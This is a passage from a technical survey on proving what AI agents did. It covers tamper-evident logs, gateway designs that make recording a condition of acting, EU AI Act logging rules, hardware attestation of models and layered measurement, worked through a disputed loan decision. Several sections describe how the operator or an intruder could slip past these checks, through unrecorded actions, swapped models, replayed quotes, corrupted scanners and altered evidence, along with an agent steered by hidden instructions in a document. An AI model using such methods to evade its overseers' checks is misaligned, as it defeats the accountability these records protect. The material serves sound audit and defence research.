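Merkle proofs, receipts and witnesses help show that nobody has removed a registered record from the log, but not that the operator recorded every action. An action that the lender's software never recorded isn't in the tree, so every proof succeeds without it.

Some of the literature blurs this difference. Kamimura says one goal of VAP is to let auditors verify that "no records have been omitted", and relies on Merkle proofs and sequence numbers for this. These can reveal a record that went missing after the software numbered it. Emirdag similarly argues that a gap in the numbers would be evidence of suppression even if an attacker controlled the recording software. But such an attacker would skip the action before numbering it, so the next action would take the next number and the custodian would see no gap.

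Emirdag's definitions also leave out some important events. The format's outcomes include "completed" and "failed", but none covers an action that a filter or a person stopped. If the agent tries to open the applicant's medical records and a filter blocks it, the agent hasn't accessed regulated data, so the lender could reasonably decide it has no material action to report. Msebenzi's format requires a record of that attempt.

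AIREP makes some omissions visible by using separate records for a decision, the instruction that passed it on, the execution and the observed effect. If the lender supplies a decision to release a loan but no record of the payment, Abak's software reports the execution as "missing" instead of assuming that it happened. But the software can only compare the records it receives, so it cannot detect the omission if the lender leaves out all four.

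### Making the record a condition of acting

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) tries to secure the second kind of completeness by making it impossible to act without leaving a record. It divides the system into components with different powers. A planner, usually the AI model, proposes an action. A gateway allows or denies it and signs the decision. An effector carries out allowed actions, and a recorder adds each event to a signed, hash-linked log.

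The effector is the only component with the credentials needed to act, such as the password to the lender's loan system. Rhodes and Kang prove that every lasting change has an earlier record if four conditions hold:

- Every lasting change within a declared boundary requires the effector's credentials.
- No other credentials can make such a change.
- The effector must obtain a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before it makes the change.
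- Nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

Every change has to go through the effector, which must wait for an acknowledgement that only the recorder can produce. The agent never has the password, so it can't decline application 118 without a record, even if an attacker has manipulated it with instructions hidden in a document.

This result covers only lasting changes. Reading the applicant's medical records changes nothing in the database, so the four conditions wouldn't force the system to record it. The log can also contain an action that never took effect, because the recorder seals the event before the effector acts, and the loan system may crash in between.

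Rhodes and Kang build this result into a wider security theorem. They imagine an attacker who tries to produce a log that passes every check although the system broke one of five guarantees, for example by acting without authorisation. The attacker's chance of success is at most

signature forgery + hash collision + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The first two terms are the chances of breaking the cryptography, multiplied by factors that grow with the number of signatures and hashes. Both terms are negligible with good algorithms. Each of the three ε terms is the chance that the deployment fails in a particular way. The table matches the theorem's seven assumptions to these terms.

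| Assumption | Term in the bound |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge the gateway's or the recorder's signatures | Signature forgery |
| Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Hash collision |
| A single gateway makes the decisions, and its key is safe | None |
| The recorder's key is safe, and its numbering never runs backwards | None |
| Every lasting change or external effect has an earlier record | ε_tc |
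| Every step declares all the data it depends on | ε_dep |
| The recorder's clock never runs backwards | ε_clock |

Rhodes and Kang don't assign values to the ε terms, which they treat as properties of a particular deployment that depend on factors such as password security. A leaked password, for example, adds to ε_tc. The theorem is useful because it makes these failures explicit, but the lawyer can't use it to determine how likely they are.

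The two assumptions that have no term in the bound matter most in the loan dispute. The bound no longer applies if somebody has compromised the gateway or the recorder. The lender runs both and also issues the passwords, so it could create a second password and use it to act without being recorded. The design suits an honest lender that worries about its agent. A lawyer who doubts the lender would benefit only if an outsider controlled the passwords and the recorder, or if she had independent evidence of how the lender had set them up.

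Rhodes and Kang tested a prototype with 10,000 trials of each kind of attack. The checking program rejected every log with an altered, reordered or deleted event, and every log in which the effector had acted without the gateway's approval. The system added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that the program rejects these logs by construction, so the tests confirm that the mechanism works but do not measure its security. The unapproved actions appeared in the logs, so the tests didn't cover an action that never reached the recorder, which is the failure that ε_tc represents.

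### What EU law requires of logs

Promoters of tamper-evident logs often cite the EU AI Act as a reason to adopt them. Kamimura's draft, dated July 2026, states that Article 12 requires "tamper-evident storage preventing log manipulation" and that the duty becomes enforceable on 2 August 2026. Emirdag summarises the same article as "tamper-resistant logging" but warns that the summary isn't legal advice.

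Articles 12 and 19 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, do not mention tamper-evidence, signatures, hashes or outside custody. Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also record details such as the start and end of each use and who verified a match.

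Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. They must keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Providers that are financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for organisations that use a high-risk system, which would include a lender that bought its agent from someone else.

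An ordinary, editable log file could therefore satisfy the wording of both articles. The Act's cybersecurity rule, in Article 15, requires resilience against tampering by unauthorised third parties, but not by the operator. In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) write that all the frameworks they compared require some protection against unauthorised changes to logs, but the four they cite for this don't include the AI Act. One of the four is the payment card industry's security standard, which they quote as requiring "tamper-proof audit trails". So an operator may have a legal or contractual duty to protect its logs that comes from outside the AI Act. Technical standards for the Act could also require more than the articles do, and Kamimura notes that an international standard on AI system logging is in development.

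The date has changed too. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The logging duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

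If a private company's high-risk system was already in use before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. A lender that started using its agent in 2026 and did not change its design would have no duty under the Act to keep these logs, even in 2028.

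## Binding a record to the machine that produced it

An outside custodian can stop the lender from quietly rewriting its records, but it stores whatever the lender's software sends, so its receipt doesn't show whether version 4 or a cheaper model declined application 118. To find out, the oracle has to connect the record to a particular program on a particular machine. It does this through caller data, a small amount of data that a program can add when it requests a quote. A hash placed there ties the quote to something outside the chip, such as the agent's decision.

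### The procedure, step by step

Suppose the lender runs its model in an enclave, and an oracle takes part while the agent decides on application 118. Afterwards the lender hands over the record, the quote and the certificates for the chip's key. The procedure has eight steps.

1. Send a nonce. The oracle sends a fresh random number before the agent decides. If no quote comes back, the oracle has no evidence either way. The server may lack the hardware, or the lender may not want to answer.
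2. Check the certificates. The oracle follows them from the key that signed the quote up to the chip maker's root certificate, which it already holds, and checks that the maker hasn't revoked any of them. If the trail doesn't reach the root, the "chip" may be a program imitating one. If the maker has revoked a certificate, the chip may be genuine, but somebody may have stolen its key or found a flaw in its firmware.
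3. Check the quote's signature. If this fails, somebody altered the quote or the file is damaged, and the oracle can't use anything in it.
4. Check the caller data. The oracle hashes the agent's output, combines the hash with its nonce and compares the result with the data in the quote. A mismatch means that the quote is an old one or belongs to a different output.
5. Compare the platform measurements with the reference values. A mismatch means that genuine hardware has reported a configuration that isn't on the approved list. The lender may have swapped the model, or it may have installed a security update that nobody has added to the list yet.
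6. Check the key that signed the records. The oracle confirms that this key belongs to the attested enclave. If it doesn't, the lender may have combined a quote from one server with a log from another.
7. Walk the evidence chain. The oracle checks the sequence numbers, hashes and signatures, and compares the latest hash with the custodian's receipt. A failure means that somebody changed or removed records after signing, or that the software lost some.
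8. Read the behavioural measurement. The oracle now looks at what the record reports, which is that the agent declined application 118 under policy 7. If the record shows that the agent broke the policy, the attestation has worked and the problem lies with the agent.

The applicant's lawyer can learn more from some of these failures than from others. A failure in the first four steps establishes almost nothing about the machine, because a measurement in a quote with a bad signature is just a number somebody supplied. A mismatch in step 5 is a finding about the machine that she can put to the lender. If the oracle reported only "failed", she couldn't tell a swapped model from a damaged file.

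### Freshness when the dispute comes later

The procedure assumes that the oracle was present when the agent made its decision, but in a real dispute it may not have been. Suppose the agent declined the application in January and the lawyer asks about it in March. If the oracle sends its nonce in March, the lender can load version 4, give the chip the hash of the January decision as caller data and return a quote that passes the first five steps. The nonce is fresh and the measurements match, but the measurements describe the server in March.

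Someone outside the lender therefore has to supply the nonce in January. The custodian could send a new nonce with each receipt for the lender to use in its next quote. The lawyer would then know that the chip signed the quote after the custodian sent the nonce. If the lender also had to register the quote, the receipt would show that the chip signed it before the custodian admitted it.

Sokolov mentions two alternatives to nonces that the internet's attestation architecture also allows. One is a timestamp from a synchronised clock, and the other is an epoch identifier, a value that a third party sends out at intervals and machines include in their quotes. Both avoid a separate exchange for every quote, but a timestamp helps in the loan case only if the lender can't set the clock.

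An attestation quote describes the machine at one moment, and the agent may act hours later. AgenTrust's *cMCP* (2026), an open-source gateway that checks and records the tool calls of AI agents, accepts an attestation for 24 hours by default. It makes a new one whenever it reloads its rules, but an unmeasured change within those 24 hours would not show in the quote. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* is an attempt to close this gap. Its announcement describes attestation at launch as well established and continuous attestation of a running system as "largely undefined".

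### Binding by output or by key

Step 4 puts the hash of the output directly into the quote, so every output needs a quote of its own. The alternative is to put a key there. The enclave generates a pair of keys when it starts, keeps the private key to itself and includes the public key in the caller data:

```
by output:  caller data = H(nonce || output hash)
by key:     caller data = H(nonce || public key)
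            the enclave then signs each record with the private key
```

One quote then covers every record that the key signs. The oracle finds the public key through the quote and uses it to check the signature on the output, so step 6 takes the place of the output hash in step 4. This suits an agent that writes thousands of records a day, but a leaked key would cast doubt on all of them. The enclave must also generate the key itself, because the lender could re-sign the chain with any key it held outside the enclave.

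*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) uses the second method in a design for public agencies that score grant proposals with a language model. The enclave creates a new key for each session and signs a bundle for every proposal. The bundle contains the model's output, the platform measurements, the attestation report, a timestamp from an outside authority, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full model input and the output. An appeal board could use the bundle to check that the agency hadn't changed a score after the model produced it.

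Bicakci writes that the attestation report certifies the session key, but his formula for the report includes only the measurements, a nonce and a timestamp. The report must also include the public key or its hash. Otherwise, the appeal board couldn't distinguish the enclave's key from one that the agency had generated on an ordinary computer.

### Sokolov's trial on an emulated chip

Sokolov also tested binding by output on the emulated TPM where he had swapped the model's digest. He made up an action record for an agent, hashed the record's outcome, combined the hash with a nonce and had the emulated chip sign a quote containing the result. He used a small checking program instead of a full verifier. The table lists his four cases and the step of the procedure that decided each one.

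| What Sokolov presented | Result | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|
| An approved state and a quote for the current nonce | Attested | None failed |
| A different digest in the model's register | Contested | 5 |
| The quote from the first case, after the checker had sent a new nonce | Expired | 4 |
| A forged outcome with the quote from the first case | Rejected without a verdict | 4 |

The replayed quote and the forged outcome fail at the same step. Sokolov could label them differently because he had set them up himself. An oracle that compares a single hash of the nonce and output detects only a mismatch, which doesn't show whether the lender reused an old quote or changed the decision. The caller data has room for both the nonce and the output hash, and storing them there separately would show which one was wrong.

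The verdict on the platform can be attested, contested or expired. Sokolov pairs it with a verdict on permission, which can be authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate and comes entirely from the agent's own record and the operator's policy. An action can therefore be both authorised and contested, if the log contains a valid approval but the hardware reports an unapproved model. Sokolov considers this the most interesting failure, and it is what the applicant's lawyer suspects. The trial covered only three of the nine possible combinations because Sokolov kept the made-up record authorised throughout.

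The platform verdicts don't cover the common situation in which the verifier has reached no conclusion. Sokolov matches them to the four trust tiers in the IETF's *Attestation Results* (2026), a draft format for what verifiers report. The tiers are affirming, warning, contraindicated and none, but he has no platform verdict for "none". If the server that lists revoked certificates is down, for example, the oracle needs a way to report that it hasn't established whether the platform is sound. The "expired" verdict is too broad, since it covers both a replayed quote, which suggests deceit, and a lapsed certificate, which may only suggest that someone forgot to renew it.

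The trial exercised steps 1, 3, 4 and 5. It left out the other four:

- Step 2: the checking program followed no certificate chain and looked for no revocations.
- Step 6: Sokolov reports no check that the key behind the action record belonged to the emulated chip.
- Step 7: there was one record, so there was no chain to walk.
- Step 8: the made-up record contained no real agent behaviour to assess.

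Step 2 matters most here because the quote that received the verdict "attested" came from a program simulating a chip. The lender could run the same program, fill its registers with the approved values for version 4 and pass every check in the trial. Only the certificate chain would reveal that the quote didn't come from a real chip. Sokolov acknowledges this limit. He also says that his matching of verdicts to the IETF's tiers is provisional and that he tested only one way of reaching each verdict. He did not test a lapsed certificate, for instance.

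A real TPM would leave a further gap, because it signs whatever caller data a program gives it. If another program on the lender's server could request quotes, it could invent a refusal, hash it and get a genuine quote for it. The quote shows that the refusal's hash reached the chip while the registers held the approved values, but not that version 4 wrote the refusal. The quote would show this too only if the reference values excluded any program that could dishonestly request one. An enclave makes such programs easier to exclude, since programs outside it can't request a quote in its name.

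Randomness also limits the conclusion. Language models often generate text partly at random, so an outsider who runs the same model on the same application may get a different answer. Sokolov notes that the binding still holds, because it concerns one particular outcome, but it can't show that the model would produce that outcome again.

His contribution is to apply existing checks to a single record of what an agent did, and he claims no new mechanism. Intel's older enclaves already had a field for caller data, and Keylime already checks TPM quotes from cloud servers continuously against reference values.

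### Who sets the reference values

In step 5, the oracle can only compare the measurements with a list of expected values that someone gives it. If the lender writes the list, a match proves only that the lender ran what it listed, which could be the cheaper model. The check therefore depends as much on who writes the list as on the chip that reports the measurements.

In Bicakci's example, a grant agency has to keep its model and scoring rubric secret, because applicants who knew them could write proposals to please the model. But the applicants want to know that the agency used the same rubric for everyone. His solution is a reference manifest, which lists the approved hashes of the model, the rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs the model. The agency signs the manifest when it adopts the policy and places it in a transparency log. After an evaluation, an independent verifier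 compares the enclave's measurements with the manifest, and neither the verifier nor the applicants need to see the rubric.

Bicakci writes that logging the manifest prevents the agency from changing the policy retroactively. The log makes a later change visible, but the agency can still log a second manifest a week later, or two on the same day. The verifier needs a rule for choosing between them, such as taking the last manifest that the agency logged before the deadline for proposals. Otherwise the agency could run either configuration and point to the manifest that matches it.

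Bicakci acknowledges that the agency also has a conflict of interest if it maintains the manifest itself. He would prefer a regulator, a standards body or a consortium to keep it, but leaves open how they would organise this. In the loan case, the audit firm can supply the hash of version 4's weights, but not the values for the rest of the server. The chip maker knows which firmware versions it considers safe, and the developers of the enclave software know their program's expected hash, so the oracle may have to combine lists from several parties.

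A manifest can match even if the model read the wrong text. Before a proposal reaches the enclave, the agency's ordinary software strips out hidden text and metadata, partly to remove instructions an applicant might have planted for the model. The enclave then checks the cleaned text against a hash in the agency's log. If the software dropped a page during cleaning, the hashes would still match. An auditor can detect this by cleaning the original file again with the same program and comparing the results. Bicakci's security analysis relies on this check, but his five verification steps include only the hash of the original file.

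Bicakci states that attestation doesn't show that a score is fair. A flawed rubric with a correct hash passes every step, so the auditor still has to judge the rubric some other way. The paper contains no implementation, and Bicakci says agencies should measure the cost of running a large model in an enclave rather than assume it is negligible.

### TRACE, field by field

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to fit most of this information into one standard record. AgenTrust's *TRACE* (2026), the maintainers' summary of version 0.1, includes a sample record for an agent that processes payments. The record uses the Entity Attestation Token, a standard internet format for claims about a device or program. It has twelve fields:

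| Field | Content in the sample | What an oracle can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| eat_profile | TRACE version 0.1 | Choose the right rules for reading the record |
| iat | The time of issue | Compare it with times from outside parties |
| subject | The agent's name and that it is in production | Check that this is the agent in dispute |
| model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | Compare the hash with the audited model's, if something measured the weights |
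| runtime | An AMD enclave, its measurement and a web address | Compare the measurement with reference values |
| policy | A hash of the rules, their version and the mode "enforce" | Compare the hash with the approved one and check the mode |
| data_class | "confidential" | Very little, since the label comes with no evidence |
| tool_transcript | A hash and a count of three calls | Ask for the transcript, hash it and compare |
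| build_provenance | Who built the software, a hash and a security level | Trace the program back to its build |
| appraisal | The verdict "affirming", the verifier's name and a link to its policy | Treat it as another party's opinion |
| transparency | A link to a public registry | Ask for proof that the record is in the registry |
| cnf | A public key | Check that this key signed the record and belongs to the enclave |

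AgenTrust states that each field is "independently verifiable" without contacting the issuer. An oracle that received only the sample couldn't carry out steps 1 to 4, because the sample contains a measurement written out as text but no nonce or chip-signed quote. The oracle would need the quote, the tool transcript and a set of reference values. The web address in the runtime field points to AMD's server for chip certificates, which helps with step 2. But AMD can't know what measurement the lender's own software should produce, so the reference values have to come from elsewhere.

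The sample's dates also conflict. Its time of issue works out to 23 June 2025, while the registry link is dated 23 June 2026. The sample is only an illustration, but an oracle should treat the same mismatch in a real record as suspicious.

The applicant's lawyer would examine the model field first. In the sample, it contains the name Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a hash of the weights. Anthropic doesn't publish those weights, so a company that uses the model over the internet has no file to hash. It would have to copy the hash from someone else, so the value wouldn't be a platform measurement.

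The cMCP gateway is the reference implementation of TRACE, software that demonstrates how to use the specification. Its name comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for how AI agents call tools. An agent sends each tool call to the gateway, which allows it, blocks it or removes part of the data, and adds the decision to a hash chain. At the end of a session, the gateway signs a record with a key that AgenTrust says never leaves the enclave. At startup, the gateway measures its own code, rules and configuration, but the agent's model isn't listed among the measurements.

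In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), a record currently covers only which tools the agent called, how the gateway decided on each call and which rules it had loaded. The tool servers are outside the enclave, so the gateway can't attest to what they did. For application 118, the lawyer could learn that the agent had looked up the credit history and that the rules permitted it, but she couldn't tell from the gateway's measurements whether version 4 made the decision. The gateway also has no record of any call that bypasses it.

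The oracle must also check what kind of hardware attested a record. On AMD and Intel enclaves, the gateway puts the hash of its code, rules and configuration into the quote's caller data. On a TPM, it puts the hash in a special storage area in the chip. AgenTrust rates the enclaves as high assurance and a TPM as medium. Except in a special case for Microsoft's cloud, the gateway by default looks for a TPM before either enclave and uses the first one it finds. A server with both could therefore produce the weaker evidence without anyone choosing it. An earlier version of *cMCP* (2026) looked for the enclaves first.

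The gateway can also run in software mode on any laptop. It still signs its records, but no hardware backs them. AgenTrust states this and intends the mode for trying out the program. An oracle that checked only the signature and the hash chain would accept such a record just as it would accept one from an enclave.

AgenTrust also provides a checking program. It accepts three optional inputs: the expected hash of the rules, a maximum age for the record and a list of trusted keys. The lawyer should supply all three herself, because without them the program can confirm little more than that the record is internally consistent.

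### A verdict inside the record

The eight steps don't cover what the oracle should do with TRACE's appraisal field, which already contains another party's verdict when the record arrives. In the sample, a verifier at a placeholder address has found the platform "affirming". The oracle could accept this verdict and skip most of the verification, or ignore it and do all the verification itself.

The oracle can rely on another verifier's verdict, as in the passport model of RFC 9334, but it must first establish that the named verifier issued it. That requires a result signed with the verifier's own key. In the sample, the appraisal consists of three pieces of text that the verifier hasn't separately signed. If the only signature is the gateway's, the oracle has only the gateway's account of what the verifier found, and a dishonest operator in software mode could write "affirming" without consulting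 any verifier.

The oracle also needs to know what the verifier checked. The IETF's draft defines a trust tier as one a verifier assigns under its own appraisal policy, so two honest verifiers can reach different verdicts on the same quote. One may require the latest firmware while the other accepts last year's. The sample links to the policy, which the oracle should read to find out who set the reference values. If the verifier took them from the lender, it has shown only that the lender's server matches the lender's list. The verdict applies to the platform and is not evidence for the data label or the tool transcript in the same record.

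The relying party also needs to know how old the verdict is. The IETF's draft describes evidence with two proofs of freshness, one for the verifier and one for the relying party. The attested machine signs the second together with the verdict, and the evidence must also let the relying party work out how much time passed between the two proofs. Without this, the lender could attach a January verdict to a March record. If the chip maker revokes the certificate in February, a verdict that was correct in January becomes outdated, but the record will still contain the word "affirming".

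If the original quote is available, the oracle should therefore appraise it independently and compare its verdict with the other verifier's. If they disagree, it should report both verdicts and the reason, because the cause may be harmless, such as a newer list of revoked certificates. If the quote isn't available, the oracle can pass on the other verifier's signed verdict under that verifier's name. It shouldn't issue its own verdict on that basis, because the lawyer would think that two parties had examined the server when only one had, and she might not know which one she was trusting.

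Siddique, chief platform officer at OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, proposes letting anyone produce the evidence and having commercial authorities vouch for it at scale. He compares these authorities to the companies that issue certificates for websites. He concedes that they would bring back some of the concentration of power that an open format is meant to avoid, and that the largest company using a format tends to shape it to its own needs. If lenders paid for these verdicts, the applicant's lawyer would also have to ask how independent the authority was of the lender.

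### Who developed TRACE and who uses it

AgenTrust introduced TRACE at an industry conference in June 2026. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that OPAQUE had contributed the specification to it. The foundation will provide neutral governance and the Coalition for Secure AI will host the technical work, but these arrangements don't amount to a security review.

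Accounts differ on who developed TRACE. The Linux Foundation credits AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi, with developing it together. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) describes OPAQUE as the developer, with support from the other four. The institute's announcement (TII, 2026) lists the institute, AMD, Intel and OPAQUE as founding collaborators and Microsoft as a supporter. All three accounts include OPAQUE and the two companies whose chips produce the quotes, AMD and Intel. These three companies have a commercial interest in demand for attestation.

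The main evidence of TRACE's adoption is the Linux Foundation's report of nearly 135,000 downloads in the first ten weeks from PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Automated systems often download a package again each time they build or test a program, so the number of users could be far lower. The count also doesn't show how many users produced a record on real hardware. In its announcement, the foundation doesn't name any organisation that uses TRACE in production.

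According to Siddique's July article, the project had tested its verifiers on a genuine AMD report from Microsoft's cloud and a genuine Intel quote from Google's, but hadn't yet tested the TPM route in the same way. Its developers were still working on placing records in a transparency log, and had left evidence about how the gateway software itself was built for a later stage. So two of the sample record's twelve fields described features that the reference implementation didn't yet fully support.

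OPAQUE's marketing claims more than this. Poireault reports that OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that if TRACE came into wide use, people could limit what AI agents may do and "prove what they actually did". Siddique makes a smaller claim for the same software, that an attestation proves which code and rules the hardware measured, provided that the chip maker's keys, the firmware and the measured program are all sound. The attestation doesn't prove that the rules were the right ones. It also assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the machine, but the lender does have that access.

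## Why the order of measurements matters

A quote protects a measurement once the chip has received it, but software takes most measurements, as it does in measured boot. A layered attestation combines results from several software components, such as the operating system and a security scanner, with the deeper ones measuring those above them. An attacker who controls a component that takes measurements can make it report approved values, so the oracle receives a genuine quote from a machine that isn't in the approved state.

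### A checker, a scanner and a system

Rowe (2016), in *Principles of Layered Attestation*, starts from a company network that admits a computer only after a virus scan. His example includes a system, a scanner and a checker. The scanner looks for malware in the system, which is everything the scanner inspects. On the lender's server, the system would include the agent's program. The checker runs in a better-protected part of the machine and confirms that the scanner is the approved version.

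Suppose an intruder has installed malware that alters the agent's loan decisions. A sound scanner would find it, so the intruder has to tamper with the scanner too. How hard this is depends on which measurement comes first.

| Order | How the intruder escapes | Time available to corrupt the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| The checker checks the scanner, then the scanner scans the system | Corrupts the scanner after the check and before the scan | Only the moments between the two steps |
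| The scanner scans the system, then the checker checks the scanner | Corrupts the scanner in advance, lets it report a clean system, then restores the original before the check | Any time before the scan |

Both measurements look clean in both rows. In the second row, the intruder still has to restore the scanner quickly, but Rowe suggests this may be easier than corrupting it quickly. The intruder's one other option in the first row is to corrupt the checker in advance so that it approves a bad scanner.

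The full example also includes the kernel, the core of the operating system, which the scanner relies on to read files. A corrupted kernel can hide the malware's folder even from an uncorrupted scanner. Something therefore has to measure the kernel before the scan as well, or the intruder can use the trick in the second row on the kernel.

### Recent or deep corruption

Rowe turns this into a theorem. For a target t, D¹(t) is the set of components that measure t, plus whatever those components rely on to run properly. D²(t) repeats the step for everything in D¹(t). In the example:

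```
D¹(system) = {scanner, kernel}
D²(system) = {checker of the scanner, checker of the kernel}
```

An attestation works from the bottom up if something has measured every member of D¹(t) before anything measures t. The exception is the root of trust, which measures the first components and which nothing else measures. Suppose an attestation works from the bottom up and every result looks clean, but t was corrupt when the scanner measured it. The theorem states that the attacker must have done at least one of two things:

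- Recent corruption: the attacker corrupted a member of D¹(t) after something had measured it and before the measurement of t.
- Deep corruption: the attacker corrupted a member of D²(t) at some earlier time.

The proof starts with a corrupt system whose result looked clean. The scanner or the kernel must therefore have been corrupt during the measurement. A checker had already measured that component. If the component was sound at the time, the attacker corrupted it afterwards, which is the recent case. If it was already corrupt, the checker should have reported it, but the checker's result looked clean, so something at the checker's level must also have been corrupt, which is the deep case.

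The oracle can make recent corruption harder by rejecting any answer that arrives too long after it sent the nonce. It has no such control over deep corruption, and the theorem doesn't measure how difficult deep corruption is. An intruder who got in through the agent may be unable to reach the checker, but the lender's own administrators may be able to change it as easily as the scanner, unless the hardware prevents them.

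The theorem also assumes that a sound measurer always detects corruption. Rowe concedes that this is false for most real systems, since a scan that examines only part of a program's data can miss a change elsewhere. He describes his results as the strongest conclusions anyone can expect from a measurement system.

### One register or several

The oracle can't watch the measurements happen, so the quote has to convey their order. A TPM register seems suited to this, because its value depends on the order of what went in. Rowe examines three ways of using the registers. Here they are for the checker and scanner alone, where *a* is the checker's result for the scanner and *b* is the scanner's result for the system:

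```
one shared register:   R  = H(H(0 || a) || b)

separate registers:    Rc = H(0 || a)
                       Rs = H(0 || b)

nested quotes:         Rc = H(0 || a)
                       Rs = H(H(0 || Q) || b),  where Q is a quote of Rc
```

With one shared register, the oracle can infer that the chip received *a* and then *b*, but not which component sent them. The values for a clean machine aren't secret, so a corrupted scanner could send both, even if the checker never ran. In the full example, a corrupted scanner fakes all five measurements this way.

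Separate registers need access control, so that only the checker can write to Rc and only the scanner can write to Rs. The oracle can then identify which component reported each result, but it can no longer determine the order of the measurements. The two registers hold the same values whichever measurement came first, so an intruder could have corrupted the scanner before the scan and restored it before the check.

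Nested quotes restore the order in which components recorded their results. Once the checker has recorded *a*, the chip issues a quote of the checker's register, and the scanner adds that quote to its own register before adding *b*. Nobody can forge the quote, so *b* must have been added after *a*. However, the scan itself may have happened earlier, because the scanner could have scanned first, waited for the quote and then recorded an old result.

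To close this gap, Rowe requires every sound component to record only its most recent measurement, and to measure again whenever a component it depends on has a new measurement. He proves that nested quotes then give the oracle the theorem's guarantee that either the measurements ran from the bottom up or the attacker managed a recent or deep corruption. He expects these rules to be hard to enforce on an ordinary operating system, but possible with SELinux, a set of strict access controls for Linux.

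Hardware was another obstacle in 2016. A TPM typically had 24 registers and could distinguish only five groups of components, so giving each component its own register required a virtual TPM, a software version without those limits. None was generally available, so Rowe had to assume one. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, including Rowe, have since built a layered system on widely available TPMs and SELinux, and they report a slowdown of about 1.3% (*Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, 2026). They designed it so that only a limited set of components matters, which leaves an attacker fewer places to hide.

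### Evidence that passes through a suspect

Measuring in the right order doesn't help if a result showing that a component is corrupt then passes through that component. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2023), also from MITRE, gives an example. A checker in the kernel finds that the scanner is corrupt. It passes this result to the scanner, which is supposed to add its own scan and send everything to the oracle. The corrupt scanner changes the bad result to a good one, so the oracle receives only clean results even though the checker was sound and ran first.

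The paper divides a machine into places, such as the kernel and the area where ordinary programs run. Each place has its own signing key, which every component there can use and no component elsewhere can. A later step in the protocol is a tampering opportunity for a measurement if two conditions hold:

- The result of the measurement reaches that step.
- No other place has signed the result on the way.

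A signature from the same place offers no protection, because a corrupted component there can change the result and sign it again.

To find these opportunities, a designer writes the protocol in Copland, a small language for describing layered attestations. Copland's formal rules turn the protocol into a graph of how evidence moves from step to step. An algorithm starts at one measurement, follows every path through the graph and keeps track of which places could still change the result without detection:

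```
after the measurement:         every place
after a signature at place p:  p alone, if p was still in the set
                               otherwise no place
after any other step:          no change
```

The algorithm lists the next step as a tampering opportunity if that step happens in a place that is still in the set. In the example, the checker's result reaches the scanner unsigned, so the set still contains every place and the scanner is an opportunity. If the kernel signs the result first, the set shrinks to the kernel. The scanner runs outside the kernel, so any change it makes would invalidate the signature.

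A designer could instead send a second copy of the result through another program. The intruder would then have to corrupt both programs, but this adds little protection if the second is easy to corrupt. The paper therefore gives another algorithm that finds every minimal set of steps an intruder would need to control to change all the copies.

*Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* also gives a procedure that automatically adds the missing signatures, each just before evidence leaves a place and only where the evidence needs it. A computer-checked proof shows that the only remaining opportunities for tampering are in the place that took the measurement. Those can't be removed, because other components in the kernel can use the kernel's key, except in the unusual case where the protocol ends with a measurement by the oracle itself.

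The software that runs such a protocol also has to keep the steps in the specified order. *An Infrastructure for Faithful Execution of Remote Attestation Protocols* (2020) explains that order matters because an attacker may compromise a component, do damage and hide the evidence before anything measures the component.

### Omega: measuring an AI agent in layers

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) applies layered measurement to AI agents. Its system, Omega, runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, an enclave large enough to hold a whole operating system. Omega uses AMD processors and an NVIDIA graphics chip that can produce its own attestation. It measures each layer only as often as the layer is expected to change.

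| When | What Omega measures | Reported time to attest |
|---|---|---|
| At start-up | The monitor that controls the other layers, the firmware, the platform software and the graphics chip | 8.3 seconds |
| The first time someone runs an application | The model, any add-on weights, the agent's code and the provider's policy | 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 for the agent |
| On every run | The user's input, the user's policy and the output | About 0.2 seconds |

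Start-up proceeds from the lowest layer up. The processor measures the monitor before the virtual machine starts. The monitor loads the firmware, which loads the platform software, and the measurements of both go into a virtual TPM that the monitor provides. Start-up continues only if these measurements match reference values stored in the monitor.

A new user sends a nonce and receives a hardware-signed report whose caller data covers the nonce, the graphics chip's report and the public key the user needs to set up an encrypted channel. On later runs, Omega hashes only what is new and combines those hashes with the stored ones and another nonce. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation. Attesting everything on each run would take about 25.7 seconds, mostly on a model that hadn't changed. Differential attestation takes less than 1% of that time.

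The model is the important entry for the loan dispute. AgenTrust's gateway doesn't measure the agent's model, but an Omega report on application 118 would. The applicant's lawyer could compare that measurement with the audit firm's hash for version 4.

This saves time, but a report with a new nonce may contain a measurement of the model that is hours old. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component continues to match its measurement after validation, and say they don't defend against its later compromise. In Rowe's terms, an attacker has hours instead of moments to corrupt a component after its measurement.

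The prototype is also less secure than the design because it lacks the hardware privilege levels that would keep agents away from the monitor and the stored measurements. The performance tests ran without the measured start-up as well. The researchers estimate that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the time a task takes.

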